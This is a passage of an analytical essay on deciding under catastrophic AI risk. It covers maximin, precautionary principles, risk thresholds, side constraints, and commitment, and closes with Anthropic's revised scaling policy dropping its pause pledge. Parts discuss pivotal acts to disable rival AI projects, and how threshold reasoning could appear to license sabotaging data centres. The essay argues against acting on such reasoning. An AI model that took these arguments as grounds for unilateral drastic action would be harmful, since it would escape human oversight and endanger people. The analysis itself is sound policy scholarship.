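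Briggs's objection has more practical force, but less for a catastrophe than for a product launch. Two launches look better together because a gain on one can offset a loss on the other, whereas no later success can offset extinction. This also weakens a common defence of maximising expected value, that people who do so fare best on average over a long series of choices. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for their results to converge on that average. Wilkinson answers that in moral matters we can average over the choices of countless people. That works for charities, where one donor's failure leaves the others free to succeed, but not if a single failure ends the series. If developers make 100 releases, each with an independent 0.4 percent risk of extinction, the overall chance of extinction is about 33 percent.

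### The interests of people now alive

Much of the trouble with enormous stakes comes from counting everyone who might ever live. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the long-term future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many good lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't be guided by this argument, because it would justify almost any sacrifice for a minuscule reduction in risk. A government that followed it could cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never come out, and voters would not keep that government in office.

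They argue instead that the interests of people alive today already justify far more protection than governments provide. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the risk of one over a century is at least 17 percent. If the risk is the same every decade, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

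Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccines, systems for detecting new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They assume these measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounted by 7 percent a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, and about $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

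No part of this calculation is fanatical, since the reduction in risk is one in 1,000 and the stakes are a few hundred million lives, valued as the government values them when it designs roads. The weakest step is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, because Shulman and Thornley offer little evidence for it. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. However, the measures would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact.

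The calculation is also less about AI than it appears. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, but a sceptic would have to believe either that $10 billion of safety research achieves almost nothing or that it backfires about as often as it helps, and neither seems likely.

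Larger projects could pass the same test if countries shared the cost. On these figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. An inspection system for a treaty might be one such project.

Unlike safety spending, a pause would take time as well as money. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people now alive of cures and other life-extending technologies. In Bostrom's models, which also count only people now alive, little or no delay is often best for that reason. The two arguments are compatible. Someone who cares only about people now alive could want governments to spend billions more on making AI safe and developers to launch it as soon as the remaining risk was low enough.

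## Precaution, risk limits and forbidden means

Anyone who would let developers launch superintelligence once the risk is "low enough" has to decide how low that is. Expected-value theory sets no fixed level, because a bigger benefit can always justify a bigger risk. Some people want firmer rules that would require a developer to guard against the worst outcome, stay below a fixed level of risk, or never use certain means.

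### Maximin

People often sum up the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces it partly to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm and often got it too late to prevent severe damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Participants at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further. They called for precautions before science had fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

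Neither statement tells the invented developer's staff which of their four options to choose. Maximin does. It tells them to find the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$\text{choose the } A \text{ with the largest } \min_{o} V(o),$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes of $A$. The staff only have to rank the outcomes, so they can use the rule without knowing any probabilities.

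Maximin can choose badly because it ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose one option is worth 7 in the better scenario and 6 in the worse one, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the better scenario is 99 percent likely, the expected values are about 7 and 14.9, and choosing the first option looks absurd.

Maximin does worse still with the developer's options. With the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 billion, the outcomes in billions of dollars are:

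| Option | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A: release now | 10 | −990 |
| B: vetted users only | 6 | −994 |
| C: delay six weeks | 8 | −992 |
| D: never release | 0 | −1,000 |

Every option can end in catastrophe, since a rival might cause one even if the company never releases its model. Maximin therefore picks A, because the company would at least have produced $10 billion of benefits before the disaster. But A is also the option most likely to lead to a catastrophe, and maximin ignores that likelihood, which is the only thing that makes the other options safer. The staff could get a different answer by counting a catastrophe they caused as more than $10 billion worse than one a rival caused. Maximin would then pick D, but the reason would be the staff's wish to avoid guilt rather than anyone else's safety.

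A related rule, minimax regret, compares each option's result with the best that any option would have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates it with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and it would harm the animals that drink there. If the lake's death is worth −12 and the harm to the animals −5, treating the lake could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than treating it. Minimax regret therefore recommends the treatment. Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is −12, while treating the lake and losing it anyway would be worth −17.

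Minimax regret doesn't help the developer either. If the staff choose A and it causes a catastrophe that D would have avoided, they do 990 worse than they could have. If they choose D and a careless rival causes a catastrophe that A would have avoided, they do 1,010 worse. So minimax regret favours A over D.

### Gardiner's conditions

Defenders of maximin don't recommend it for every decision. Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who writes about climate change, would limit it to situations that meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and he later added a fourth:

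- The decision-makers don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The second condition makes sense only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. None of the developer's options guarantees an acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, and he doesn't have to recommend A. But this also means the staff can't use his principle to choose an option.

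It is more useful to someone who can rule out the disaster without giving up too much. Gardiner thinks climate change meets his conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 percent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out that a permanent loss of that size would delay the doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062. A government might make the same argument for a worldwide halt to AI development if it was sure that the halt would hold.

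With AI, the dispute is mostly about the second condition. Someone who expects AI to bring better advertising and faster paperwork can give up those gains more easily than a patient whom superintelligence might cure. The third condition is also a problem, because a halt might itself have unacceptable outcomes if it led to war or to secret military projects. A six-week delay meets the second condition much more easily than a permanent ban, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

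The first condition is easy to overstate. Engineers who put a risk between 0.2 and 2 percent don't know its exact probability, but they know enough to prefer it to a risk between 20 and 50 percent. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is that the probabilities are unclear, so we should assume they are unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more weight even when the probabilities are clear, as in her risk-weighted expected utility. Neither reason requires the engineers to ignore what they know about the probabilities.

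Almost everybody who writes about precaution accepts the fourth condition, according to Hopster, even though they dispute most other things about the principle. Under this condition, the staff can ignore the anonymous email about 10⁴⁰ tortured beings, but they can't ignore extinction merely because experts disagree about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts AI among the activities where scientists dispute whether a threat exists, and argues that such threats can still call for precautionary regulation under international law.

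Maximin may also be too narrow an account of caution. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's claim to have found a core principle, and argues that several different practices used in navigation fit our intuitions better. A captain who slows down in fog and keeps well clear of rocks is being careful, but she isn't comparing worst cases, because the ship could sink at any speed.

### Steel's version

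The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a broader objection to precaution in *Precautions & nature*. He argues that regulation always creates risks of its own, so the precautionary principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". A regulator that forbids release because it might cause a catastrophe would also have to forbid the ban, since the ban might push development into secret laboratories. A weaker version of the principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, avoids the contradiction, but Sunstein thinks it is trivial because everyone already accepts it.

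Steel (2011), in *Robust Decision Making and the Dilemma Objection to the Precautionary Principle*, set out to avoid this choice between incoherence and triviality. His later book gives the principle a general form: if an activity threatens a certain harm, and the evidence for the threat meets a certain standard, people should take a certain precaution. Whoever applies the principle specifies the harm, the standard of evidence and the precaution, subject to two requirements. "Consistency" requires that the same principle not also condemn the precaution it recommends. "Efficiency" requires people to choose the cheapest precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

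Suppose the staff begin with the rule "don't choose an option that has any chance of catastrophe". This rules out both A and D, so it fails the consistency test. They could instead reject any option with a risk above 0.5 percent, which rules out A and C and leaves B and D. Compared with immediate release, B gives up $4 billion in benefits and D gives up $10 billion, so B is the efficient choice, and it also has the highest expected value.

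With a limit of 0.35 percent, only D would pass. Steel advises choosing a safety target first and then using the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results. If the staff treated their estimates as exact, following this advice would lower the limit until only D passed. At a loss of $1,000 billion, D would be a poor choice by expected value. But a standard of evidence can be qualitative, such as whether precedents suggest that the technology causes the harm. Such evidence can't distinguish a 0.3 percent risk from a 0.4 percent one, so both B and D would pass, and the staff would choose B because it is cheaper.

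Steel's version answers Sunstein, but it requires the staff to weigh means again. To test a precaution for consistency, they must estimate whether it would backfire. To find the most efficient one, they must compare costs and ask which precautions would work. They no longer have to put a dollar value on the catastrophe, which helps when they can't agree on one, but they still need nearly everything else in an expected-value calculation.

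The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* raises two objections. First, the word "catastrophe" is unclear. Steel thinks climate change could be catastrophic but that losing up to 3.5 percent of the world's production to a carbon tax would not be, and he doesn't explain how to compare a disaster for health with one for the economy. Second, his approach can count the same harm two or three times, because he wants scientists to be cautious when they assess evidence, governments to tell regulators to be cautious, and regulators to use cautious rules.

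Suppose scientists estimate a model's risk at 0.2 percent and double it to be safe. The regulator doubles it again, to 0.8 percent, and compares it with a limit that legislators had cut from 1 percent to 0.5 as a precaution. The model fails the test, although the first estimate was only a fifth of the original limit. Each step looks modest, but together they make the test eight times as strict. The remedy is to apply one safety margin openly. Toxicologists do this when they divide a dose that is acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to set a dose for people.

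Steel's best evidence for precaution is historical. He finds many cases in which people acted too late against a danger and relatively few in which excessive caution delayed a useful technology. This is a good reason to take early warnings seriously, but the comparison is probably biased because, unlike the victims of asbestos, patients who died because a company never developed a drug can't be identified.

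A different advantage of the Wingspread rule about the burden of proof is that it gives developers a reason to test their models, because they have to show that the models are reasonably safe. If they could sell a model until somebody else proved it dangerous, they would have a reason not to look for dangers. The rule doesn't have to demand certainty, which no developer could provide.

### Fixing a limit on risk

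Steel's version worked only once the staff had chosen a level of risk, so one might keep that level as a limit and drop the rest. A risk limit rules out any action whose probability of catastrophe is too high, whatever its benefits. The limit has to be above zero. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a rule that excludes every option with any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome, which would leave the developer with no options.

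*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such limits. American aviation regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits like these, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

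The best argument for a limit is that people can set it before they know which answer they want. A developer with a finished model and impatient investors can easily persuade itself that a 1 percent risk is tolerable, but that will be harder if it promised a year earlier to stop at 0.5 percent. A limit also protects outsiders. A limit of 0.5 percent would have ruled out A, which the developer preferred when it counted only its own gains and losses.

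The main objection is that a limit ignores benefits. If the loss would be $1,000 billion, a model with a 0.6 percent risk and $50 billion in benefits has an expected value of $44 billion, yet the limit forbids it. A model with a 0.4 percent risk and $4.1 billion in benefits passes, though its expected value is only $0.1 billion. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can set a less strict limit to allow for large benefits. This works for a whole class of models whose benefits are roughly known. But if developers can ask for a higher limit whenever a new model looks valuable, they will always ask, and the approach won't work.

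Regulators could copy limits from other industries, as most regulators have done, but the resulting limits would be strict. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, different authorities accept annual probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. At $10 million per life, the developer's catastrophe is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and choosing B over D adds a one-in-1,000 chance of it. If that risk fell within a single year, it would be 1,000 times the most lenient limit, for a disaster 100 times as large. The developer would have to argue that AI is worth far more than the activities those limits cover, or admit that it is asking the public to accept an extraordinary risk.

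### Whose risk counts?

A limit also needs a baseline. Because of rivals, even D carries a 0.3 percent risk, so a limit of 0.2 percent on total risk would forbid all four options. It makes more sense to limit the risk the company adds. Compared with D, B adds 0.1 percentage points, C adds 0.4 and A adds 0.7.

But this lets companies excuse themselves by pointing to one another. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and releasing either would lead to the same disaster. Each can claim that its release adds no risk because the other will release anyway, so both pass the test and the disaster happens. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting rivals' expected systems could make every company reckless because it expects the others to be. A regulator could prevent this by measuring each release against a world in which no comparable model was available. That baseline would be unrealistic,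 but it would treat the two companies alike and give neither an excuse.

The limit must also cover the total risk. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that faced separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could meet each one and still impose a total risk that nobody had approved.

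### Deciding or informing

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, the leading developers had no clear limits on the probability of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had instead published frameworks based on capability thresholds, under which a company tests whether a model can do certain dangerous things and requires certain safeguards if it can. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify the level they choose. Signatories define their own risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of probability. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

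Capabilities are easier to test than risks. Engineers can check whether a model gives correct instructions for making a toxin. To estimate the risk, they would also have to know how many people want to use those instructions, how many could carry them out, and how well the authorities would respond. But a capability threshold set without estimating how likely harm is may be far too strict or far too lax, and two thresholds in the same framework may allow very different levels of danger.

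Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk limits and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first set a limit on risk. It would then trace how a model could cause harm, estimate how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and require stronger safeguards at that level of capability. The company would rely mainly on capability tests for day-to-day decisions. This approach lets people estimate the risk earlier, when less money depends on the result, though it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

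They also think that limits on risk should, for now, inform decisions rather than determine them, because estimates of the risk from AI are so unreliable. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) runs into the same difficulty over whether AI systems can suffer. It argues that people who can't tell which side of a probability threshold a system falls on can't be confident that they are applying a precautionary rule correctly. B's estimated risk is 0.4 percent, so under a strict limit of 0.4 percent, the whole decision would depend on an error too small for anyone to detect.

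A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each step towards harm. For a biological weapon, the steps might be that an attacker gets the idea, acquires the materials, produces enough, prepares it and releases it. If each step had a 30 percent chance given the ones before, all five would happen about 0.24 percent of the time. An assessor who dishonestly halved one figure would halve the overall estimate, but a company that controlled all five could halve each and make the risk look 32 times smaller.

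A limit that only informs decisions loses much of its original advantage, because managers who may treat it as one consideration among several can persuade themselves to exceed it. Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which crossing the limit triggers a fixed procedure, such as notifying the board or a regulator that can veto the release, or bringing in outside testers. This seems the best use of a limit while the estimates are poor. An inaccurate estimate would then cause an unnecessary review instead of an unnecessary ban, and managers could not approve the release alone.

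### Side constraints

A limit on risk restricts how dangerous an action may be. Other rules restrict how an agent may treat people, even when treating them badly would reduce the danger. Robert Nozick called these rules side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone whose goal is to minimise killing would kill one person to prevent five other killings, but someone who accepts a side constraint against killing would refuse, because the constraint forbids them to kill even when doing so would reduce the total number of killings.

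Nozick argues that each person has a separate life. A patient may accept pain today for better health next year, because the same person gets both. If a government kills one citizen to save five, the five gain but the victim gets nothing in return. Critics ask how it can be wrong to reduce the number of killings if killing is so terrible. Defenders answer that the victim has a complaint against the killer that a larger number of survivors can't cancel.

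In a milder version of this choice, a developer's employee could forge one test result to start an investigation that would stop five rivals from forging theirs. The goal of reducing forgery would favour forging the result, but a constraint against forgery would forbid it. Constraints likewise forbid sabotage, theft, and murdering an obstructive delegate to save a treaty.

Constraints are less helpful with options A to D. None of those options involves deliberately harming anyone, but all of them leave some risk of killing people. A constraint against imposing any risk of death would forbid driving, while a constraint against only intended deaths would let the company release a model however likely it was to kill people by accident. Defenders of constraints therefore have to say how much risk people may impose on others without their consent, so they also need something like a risk limit.

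### Distrusting one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky supports similar prohibitions for a different reason. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argues that evolution may have given people a tendency to seize power in the sincere belief that they are doing it for others, and then to use it for themselves. If so, a person's belief that it is right to seize power is poor evidence that it is. He compares this to running on "corrupted hardware", and argues that people who know about the fault should adopt a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the tribe, and follow it even when cheating would help the tribe.

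Philosophers often ask whether it would be right to push one person in front of a train if this was certain to save five. Yudkowsky thinks it is a dodge to reply that a human being can't have that certainty, because life can force such choices on us. He thinks the rule against sacrificing one person to save five is a good one for humans but not a basic truth about morality. He would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged that it should make that sacrifice, since he thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a product of human evolution. One worry is that flawed humans will design the AI and may be unable to check whether they have given it their own flaws.

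Yudkowsky's argument applies to plans for a pivotal act. If a team concludes that it must disable every other AI project, acting on that conclusion would make it the most powerful group in the world. By his reasoning, the team should therefore trust the conclusion less than it would trust an argument for closing its own laboratory.

Since the rule rests on its consequences, we can ask when it pays. Let $p$ be the chance that people are right when they feel sure that a forbidden act is for the best, $G$ the good it does if they are right, and $H$ the harm if they are wrong. The rule does better than their judgement when

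$$pG < (1-p)H.$$

If such people are right one time in 100, they should keep the rule unless the possible good, $G$, is more than 99 times the possible harm, $H$. Even preventing extinction might not pass that test, because a mistaken pivotal act could start a nuclear war or cause the extinction it was meant to prevent, so $H$ grows along with $G$. Higher stakes may also make people less reliable, because they make almost anything easier to excuse. The argument for keeping the rule is much weaker when an act could do little harm, such as lying to a thief who is stealing a model.

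### General rules and particular calculations

General rules can be worth following even when nobody stands to gain power. If a president's adviser calculates that censoring a professor would do slightly more good than harm, and the president can't find a mistake, it would still be sensible to refuse. The calculation may have missed something, such as the effect on other professors, and censorship has turned out badly in the past.

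This kind of caution is compatible with expected value if we treat the general rule as evidence. Suppose bans on new technologies have on average done $5 billion more harm than good, and the result for any one ban typically differs from that average by about $5 billion. An analyst estimates that a new ban would bring a net benefit of $1 billion, but such estimates are typically wrong by $10 billion. The standard way to combine the two figures is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error, so the record counts four times as much as the estimate:

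$$\frac{4\times(-5) + 1\times 1}{5} = -3.8.$$

The analyst should expect the ban to do $3.8 billion of harm, and would have to estimate a benefit of more than $20 billion before it was worth imposing. So a general rule can justify asking for strong evidence without settling the question permanently.

It is hard to decide which past technologies to compare AI with. If AI is like bicycles, history is a reason not to ban it, but if it is like asbestos or nuclear weapons, history is a reason for caution. Someone who cites "the lesson of history" has usually already chosen a comparison and should defend that choice.

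### Constraints at any stakes

Absolutists hold that an agent must keep to a constraint whatever the consequences, so an absolutist about killing must refuse to kill one person even to save eight billion. Few people can accept that. Nozick himself left open whether side constraints hold when breaking them would avert a catastrophe.

Threshold deontology is the view that a constraint holds until the consequences of keeping it would be bad enough, after which consequences determine what is right. On one version, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five but permissible to save a million. This fits most people's judgements, but it is hard to say where the threshold lies or why. If it were 1,000 lives, a government could not kill one person to save 999, but it could if one more person were in danger. It is strange that putting one more person in danger would allow the other 999 to be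 rescued.

One reply is that vague boundaries are common and don't make the clear cases unclear. No single hair separates bald from not bald, but some people are definitely bald. The reply holds for clear cases, since nobody needs an exact threshold to see that a company may not kill a critic to protect its launch date.

Uncertainty creates a worse problem when extinction is at stake. If the threshold is 1,000 lives saved in expectation, a one in eight million chance of saving eight billion people meets it. Almost anyone who fears an AI catastrophe could then claim to be permitted to sabotage a data centre or kill an engineer, so the constraint would protect nobody. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by requiring that the act be necessary and likely to succeed, and that the catastrophe be imminent and probable without it.

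But people who are ready to break a constraint are usually sure that they meet such conditions, and Yudkowsky's argument gives them a reason to doubt it. They could reasonably ask outsiders to judge the evidence before they act. A government that wants to shut down a dangerous project by force can present its case to a court or to its allies. A team that has to keep its plan secret can't do this, and it should treat its certainty as much weaker evidence that it meets the conditions.

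## Committing to a decision and revising it

Limits and constraints protect people only if companies keep to them when doing so becomes expensive. A developer that drops its risk limit when a finished model exceeds it might as well not have set one. But a developer that learns its limit is making people less safe should revise or drop it. Developers need a way to tell these situations apart, preferably before they have a model to sell.

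### Why intentions resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) distinguishes intentions from desires. Stronger considerations can outweigh a desire to delay a release, but an intention to delay settles the question. The developer's staff stop asking whether to delay and start working out how, including who will test the safeguards by attacking them and what to tell customers. They also rule out plans that conflict with the delay, such as a launch event next Friday.

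None of this would work if the staff reopened the question every morning. Deliberation takes time, and other people, such as outside testers who have turned down other work, rely on the result. Bratman therefore thinks that a rational agent normally keeps an intention unless something gives it a reason to reconsider. He judges the agent's habits of reconsidering, not each occasion. A habit can be good even if it sometimes preserves a plan that a fresh look would have changed, as long as it serves the agent well overall. The staff should reconsider the delay if they discover that thieves have copied the model, but not because an impatient investor calls.

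A safety pledge needs this stability more than most plans do, because a company makes the pledge for the moment when it will least want to keep it. By then its managers may sincerely believe the danger is smaller than they once thought. Bratman discusses a similar case, in which a pianist who dines before each evening's performance plans to refuse a second glass of wine because it would spoil his playing. When a friend offers him one, he would rather drink it. Bratman suggests considering how the pianist will feel once the evening is over. If he will be glad he refused, he can rationally stick to his plan even though he now prefers the wine.

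The same test gives the opposite result in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin that would make you ill for a day. You would drink it tomorrow afternoon, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. By then the payment will already be settled, so drinking would only make you ill, and afterwards you would wish you hadn't. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink it.

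Some pledges to pause may resemble the toxin puzzle. Suppose a company announces that it will stop training if it can't make its models safe. The announcement makes its engineers work harder on safeguards and perhaps encourages rivals to do the same. If the safeguards still aren't ready and the rivals are racing anyway, stopping may no longer do any good. This is very different from managers wanting to drop a pledge because keeping it would cost them money.

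### The value of knowing

The invented developer's staff can calculate the cost of a pledge that ignores new evidence. Option B (vetted users only) is worth $2 billion. Option C (the six-week delay) is worth $5 billion if the repairs work and −$3 billion if they fail. Both results are equally likely, so C is worth $1 billion on average and the staff choose B.

If they knew beforehand whether the repairs would work, they would choose C in the good case and B in the bad one, for an average of $3.5 billion. The knowledge is therefore worth up to $1.5 billion. If $q$ is the chance that the repairs work, its value in billions of dollars is

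$$\big[\,5q + 2(1-q)\,\big] - \max(2,\; 8q-3).$$

The knowledge is worth the most, about $1.9 billion, when $q$ is 62.5 percent and the staff would otherwise be indifferent between B and C. When $q$ is 95 percent, it is worth only $0.25 billion, because the staff would choose C anyway and would seldom be wrong.

The value of a plan also depends on when the staff learn whether the repairs work. The plan to delay, test the repairs and then decide who gets the model was worth $2.4 billion. That is $1.1 billion less than if the staff knew the test result in advance, because when the repairs fail, the company has already spent six weeks finding out.

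No real test is perfect, so suppose a quick trial correctly predicts whether the repairs will work 80 percent of the time. After a good result, C is worth 8 × 0.8 − 3 = $3.4 billion, so the staff choose it. After a bad one, they choose B. The average value is $2.7 billion, and the trial is worth $0.7 billion. If the trial were right only 60 percent of the time, C would be worth $1.8 billion after a good result, still less than B. The staff would then choose B whatever the result, so they should pay nothing for the trial.

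A test is also worthless to a company that won't act on the result. Suppose the staff can get perfect knowledge, but after a bad result the managers persuade themselves to choose C half the time. The average payoff then falls from $3.5 billion to $2.25 billion. If they always choose C, it falls to $1 billion, less than if they had chosen B without any test. The company therefore gains most by committing in advance to a rule for using the result, which is worth $2.5 billion more on average than committing to C whatever happens.

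### Launching when the tests allow it

In Bostrom's last model of superintelligence, the developer runs another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. On his assumptions, its estimates after two rounds would be:

| Results | Chance of these results | Average risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 48.6% | 13% |
| One pass, one failure | 30.8% | 45% |
| Two failures | 20.6% | 56% |

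Without any tests, the estimated risk would be 32 percent in every case. A developer that promised to launch on the date of the second test would launch some systems at 56 percent risk, and one that promised to wait another five years would hold back systems that had passed twice. A rule that bases the launch decision on the test results avoids both mistakes.

Bostrom computes the best rule and compares it with the best choice for a developer that has the same initial doubts but never sees a test result. Testing helps in every version he tries, either by allowing an earlier launch or by lowering the risk at launch. The rule usually leads to a launch within a year or two, or later if the system starts out very dangerous.

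The improvement is small in percentage terms. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and too insensitive to reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, though they can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible. He adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

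AI companies don't publish rules as exact as this. But anyone can ask what goal a company stated, which alternatives it considered, how likely it thought its choice was to work, what downsides it expected, and what would change its mind. The answers help show whether a company that changes course has learned something or has merely given in.

### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's exception

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Many people took this to mean that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes the promise.

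Anthropic says it aims to make sure that the benefits of its models outweigh the harms for the whole world. It argues that the world's safety depends on the combined risk from all developers. If one paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

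Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it plans to keep its existing protections against helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. For systems that could automate AI research, it recommends security that would withstand the strongest attackers not bound by a similar agreement, but it won't commit to providing that security unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks.

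Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the new policy, whose development he led. He says that the company had learned from faults in the old design, and that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. He doesn't claim that the risk from AI had suddenly changed or that regulation had just become less likely.

Karnofsky's best evidence comes from Anthropic's time in what he calls the grey zone, where a company can prove neither safety nor danger. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once expected a company to cross a clear threshold and then warn the public. He now thinks a company may stay in the grey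 zone for a long time, and that if it paused during that time, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also worried about the next set of safeguards. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach capabilities that called for protection against government-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect. He thinks either would be a bad idea for Anthropic unless others did the same.

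On this account, the old pledge was like the intention to drink Kavka's toxin. It had already done much of its good by getting the company to work on safeguards, and carrying it out would have done harm. Karnofsky credits the pledge with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He says the pledge didn't have to be unbreakable to have this effect, because people will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public standard.

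Critics see an ordinary broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is abandoning many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always called the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Yudkowsky, quoted in a discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

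Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. He would like people to judge each change on its merits, which is reasonable for most company policies. But outsiders usually can't judge the merits of a safety decision because the company has most of the evidence, which is why they wanted a promise.

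The problem of racing rivals was also already known in 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first described such policies. METR suggested letting a company continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down that language. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead explains in its risk reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, which is much less embarrassing to publish than an admission that its work is unsafe.

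Anthropic does seem to have learned about the grey zone, which is a good reason to change how it assesses risk but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because a rule about acting before anyone can prove danger is most useful when nobody can prove it. Anthropic also dropped the promise when it expected that keeping it would become very expensive within two years. The new policy may be better for the world, but on the public evidence the pledge to pause counts as an abandoned commitment.

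Anthropic hasn't published the estimates that would show whether the trade was worth it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), offered some illustrative ones. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if another company does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet unless it persuades the others to stop. If a pause that everybody joined would raise the chance to 95 percent, and $p$ is the chance that they join, Anthropic should pause when

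$$0.95p + 0.6(1-p) > 0.8,$$

which requires $p$ to be above 57 percent. But someone who thinks Anthropic is only slightly more careful than its rivals might replace the 80 percent with 65, and $p$ would then need to be only about 14 percent. The argument for the new policy therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, a subject on which it is not a neutral judge.

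Anthropic has kept revising its policy and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. Frequent changes suit a document that records what engineers have learned, but they make it harder for outsiders to rely on it.

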